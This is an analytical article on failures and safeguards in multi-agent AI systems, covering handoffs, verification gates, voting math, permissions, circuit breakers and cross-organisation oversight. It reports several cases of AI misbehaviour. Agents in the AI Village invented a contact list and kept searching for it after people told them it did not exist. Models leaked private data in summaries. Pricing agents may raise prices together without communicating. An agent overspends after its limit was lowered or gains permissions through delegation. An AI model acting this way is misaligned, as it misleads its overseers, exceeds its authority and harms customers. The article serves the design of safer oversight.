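*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a poor handoff with an invented travel booking. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends a booking agent an accurate summary that leaves out the departure airport and cabin class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had used a structured form, both fields would have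 been empty and the booking agent would have asked about them.

The form catches missing information but not a wrong guess. If the chatbot had guessed and entered the head office airport, the form would have been complete, but the ticket would still have been wrong. Sending the contractor's original message with the form would let the booking agent compare the two. Companies that Reid and colleagues consulted often pass on the full context this way.

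The researchers rank structured handoffs among the most valuable controls, but they cite no experiment that changed only the handoff. They rely partly on MAST's figure for mistakes between agents, which includes many mistakes that involve only one agent.

Agents that pass on everything can also expose confidential information. In tests cited by Reid and colleagues, models leaked private information at a rate of roughly 40% when they summarised meetings for several parties, even with explicit privacy instructions. One remedy is to give the agents placeholders instead of names and account numbers. Ordinary software then inserts the real values at the end, after checking that the recipient is allowed to see them.

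### What a gate can catch

A verification gate checks one agent's output before another agent uses it. It helps when the second agent relies on a correct result that the first can't guarantee. The ten-step agent from the first section, with an independent 5% chance of error at each step, gets every step right in about 60% of runs. If a gate after each step catches and repairs 80% of the errors, the error rate per step falls to 1% and the success rate rises to about 90%:

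$$(1 - 0.05 \times 0.2)^{10} = 0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$$

The gain shrinks if the checker makes the same mistakes as the worker. Let $s$ be the share of the worker's errors that the checker would also make and therefore never catches. If the gate still catches 80% of the others, the remaining error rate per step is

$$0.05 \times \left(s + 0.2(1-s)\right)$$

| Share of errors the checker also makes | Errors left per step | All ten steps correct |
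|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 90% |
| A quarter | 2% | 82% |
| Half | 3% | 74% |
| All | 5% | 60% |

When the worker and the checker share half of the errors, the gate raises success by 14 points instead of 30.

Gates can also do harm by rejecting correct work. If this gate rejects 5% of correct results and the attempted repair spoils one in five of those, the error rate per step rises from 1% to almost 2%. Success then falls from 90% to 82%, even if the checker shares none of the worker's mistakes. Each false alarm also wastes time, as in the robot benchmark *LADDER*, where the camera check missed many completed subgoals.

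Direct evidence on gates in agent teams is limited. Adding verification to ChatDev came with a gain too small to rule out chance. In tests by Google and MIT, centralised teams, whose orchestrators check results, did better than a single agent on some tasks and worse on others. The position of a gate probably matters. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure and the later agents corrected few of the earlier errors. This favours checking the plan before any agent acts on it. A final check against the user's original request is also useful, because every step can pass its own gate and the result can still differ from what the user asked for.

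A human approval gate can fail even when the reviewer does the job well. One developer in the survey by Shah and colleagues described workflows that got stuck waiting for approval because the coordination software failed to trigger the next step.

### Voting and the limits of more voters

With voting, several agents do the same step and the most common answer wins. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from the company Lyzr. The system divides a task into small steps and runs each step five times, on models from different companies. Software groups answers with similar meanings and chooses the largest group. If the vote is too divided, the system adds up to four voters at a time, to a maximum of 13.

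Patel and colleagues report that when each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, five votes reduce the error rate to 0.11%, and the expanded system reduces it to 3.4 errors per million. If errors are independent, the chance that at least three of five voters are wrong is

$$10(0.05)^3(0.95)^2 + 5(0.05)^4(0.95) + (0.05)^5 \approx 0.0012$$

According to the paper's appendix, the reported error rates come from this kind of calculation. They are therefore predictions rather than counts of mistakes in the three business applications the paper describes.

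The prediction for the expanded system doesn't follow even if errors are independent. The system adds voters only when the first five disagree enough, so a wrong answer with four of the five votes wins immediately. Under the formula's assumption that wrong answers agree, at least four of the first five voters are wrong in about 30 steps per million, almost nine times the reported rate.

Shared errors matter much more. The paper estimates the correlation between voters' errors at 0.42 for one model with the same settings and 0.08 for models from different families. It also gives a formula for the effect, where $\rho$ is the correlation:

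$$\text{error rate} \le (1-\rho) \times \text{rate with independent errors} + \rho \times 0.05$$

The formula assumes that all the voters are right or wrong together on a share $\rho$ of steps. The table applies it to five voters and a ten-step task, assuming that errors at different steps are independent.

| Who decides | Correlation | Errors per step | All ten steps correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | | 5% | 60% |
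| Five independent voters | 0 | 0.12% | 99% |
| Five voters from different model families | 0.08 | 0.5% | 95% |
| Five voters with the same model | 0.42 | 2.2% | 80% |

At a correlation of 0.08, the formula gives an error rate of at least 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million, however many agents vote. This is more than a thousand times the reported rate of 3.4 per million. Patel and colleagues write that the design tolerates correlations up to about 0.99, but by their formula, 13 voters reach 3.4 errors per million only if the correlation is below about 0.00005.

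Even so, reducing a 5% error rate to 0.5% would be a large improvement. It requires five to 13 runs per step and increases waiting time by about 47%, though Patel and colleagues say that using cheap models still costs 80% less than using expensive ones. They also accept that voting can't correct an error that every agent makes. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

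Voting compensates for unreliable components better than it repairs a mismatch between layers. If the handoff contains only "Springfield", without a state, all five voters may choose the same wrong city.

### A list that never existed

Agents that share files can mislead one another without sending a message. In the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, four agents worked together in 2025 to organise an event. Reid and colleagues describe how OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. The agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, spending more than eight hours each, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

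Inventing the list was a component fault. The long search also involved a mismatch, because the agents treated a file's existence as evidence that its subject was real, which a file system does not guarantee. A record of each file's creator and source would have shown that Claude Sonnet had created this one without a source. Software outside the agents should keep that record, since an agent that invents a list can also invent a source for it.

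Nobody has rerun the episode with such records, and Reid and colleagues don't consider any of the available controls a complete fix. The agents already came from more than one company, so using different models had not stopped the error from spreading. Recorded origins help only if agents check them, and these agents might not have, since they ignored direct corrections.

### Limited permissions

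In another invented example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets a purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, a manager corrects the limit to $10,000 in the permissions system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. If the designers required only that first check, the agent and the permissions system both worked as specified, and the mismatch was in how long the agent relied on the result. A second check just before the purchase would have prevented the overspending.

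Delegation creates a similar gap. An agent that isn't allowed to delete records can ask one that is, and the second agent may assume that someone has approved the request. To prevent this, designers can give each agent only the permissions its task needs and check every sensitive action against the permissions of the person who started the task. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* proposes a policy gateway between the model and every tool that changes something outside it, so that the model can't call those tools directly. When a supervising agent stops, the agents under it should stop too, or they may keep running unsupervised.

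Each check adds a delay, and a narrowly restricted agent can do fewer useful tasks. Permissions also don't prevent an agent from making mistakes within its limits, such as spending $9,000 on the wrong servers.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops calls to a failing component once its error rate passes a set threshold, so that the rest of the system doesn't wait for it. AWS's *AGENTREL01-BP02 Establish modular, fault-isolated layers* recommends documented contracts between layers and a defined fallback for each connection. An agent that can't reach its long-term memory might continue with only the current conversation, and operators can turn off one unreliable tool without stopping the whole agent. AWS gives no measurements of how much this helps.

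A fallback can itself cause a mismatch. AWS suggests, among other fallbacks, returning a saved answer instead of running a fresh search. If a sales agent receives yesterday's price in the same format as today's, it may quote the old price to a customer. The message therefore has to state the price's age, and the sales agent needs a rule for handling old prices. Circuit breakers respond only to errors that software can detect, so a component that quickly returns plausible wrong answers will not trigger one.

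### Testing the agents and their reviewers together

Tests of single agents miss most of these problems. Reid and colleagues recommend testing the complete system in an isolated environment, starting with few agents and few permitted actions. The testers then introduce faults such as corrupted messages, late replies and unavailable helpers, and observe whether the system keeps them from spreading.

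Such tests need many repetitions, because the same starting point can lead to different results. Even 300 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%. The result may stop applying when someone adds an agent or changes a connection.

Companies can test human reviewers in the same way, by adding known bad outputs to the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch under a normal workload. Reid and colleagues also suggest a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the company adds reviewers, slows the agents down or pauses the less important ones, although slowing or pausing agents delays useful work. This maximum sets the explicit limit that was missing between Waymo's cars and its remote staff, and it would keep CASE's error budgets from overloading reviewers.

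### Who can see and stop the agents

Most of these controls assume that someone can inspect and stop every agent. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote their framework for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which published it in August 2026. The framework sorts systems by the rules that bind all their agents, because those rules determine who can act when something goes wrong, but it doesn't prescribe particular controls.

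| | One organisation | Several organisations with shared rules | No common rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the rules** | The organisation | The members together, or a platform | Each organisation for its own agents, plus voluntary standards |
| **Who can see what** | The organisation can log every agent | Each member sees its own agents, and shared monitoring can show patterns across all of them | Each organisation sees its own agents and what others choose to disclose |
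| **Who can stop what** | The organisation can stop any agent | Members stop their own agents, and a platform can suspend others | Each organisation can stop only its own agents |
| **How to undo an action** | Restore an earlier state | Use a cancellation period or a dispute process | Often impossible without the other side's cooperation |

Within one organisation, the same managers can require structured handoffs, read all the logs and shut down the whole team of agents. A company may wrongly believe it is in this position when a customer uses an AI agent to contact the company's service agent. The system then includes an agent that the company doesn't control.

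When several organisations share rules, they need more than a common message format. Two companies can use the same "deadline" field for different things, so their agreement has to define the term. They also need compatible logs, because neither can reconstruct a failed transaction from its own logs alone.

Some failures are visible only to the operator of the shared system. Suppose several shops use pricing agents on one marketplace, and each agent learns that rivals match its price cuts. The agents may all settle on high prices without exchanging a message. Each agent maximises its shop's profit as instructed, but the marketplace operator relies on the shops to compete. A single shop has little reason to intervene, but the operator can compare price movements and suspend the agents. Something similar may already have happened with simpler software. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German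 petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after those competitors adopted pricing algorithms.

Without common rules, an organisation may not know how many parties it is dealing with. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them. An owner of many agents could have them praise one another to create a false reputation. Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown agent as potentially hostile. A company can limit its own agent to a few actions that can't do much harm, or let it deal only through services that follow voluntary standards for identity and security. The second option leaves the agent more useful, but no widely trusted body yet issues identities for agents.

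Much of the framework's advice on agents from different organisations is about systems that barely exist. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents on purpose, even within the company, and many of their systems had only one agent active at a time. It is easier to predict where nobody will have the authority to act than how such systems will fail. For example, if an attacker compromises a popular tool in a public registry, the registry's operator can withdraw it, but nobody can order every company to stop the agents that have already used it.
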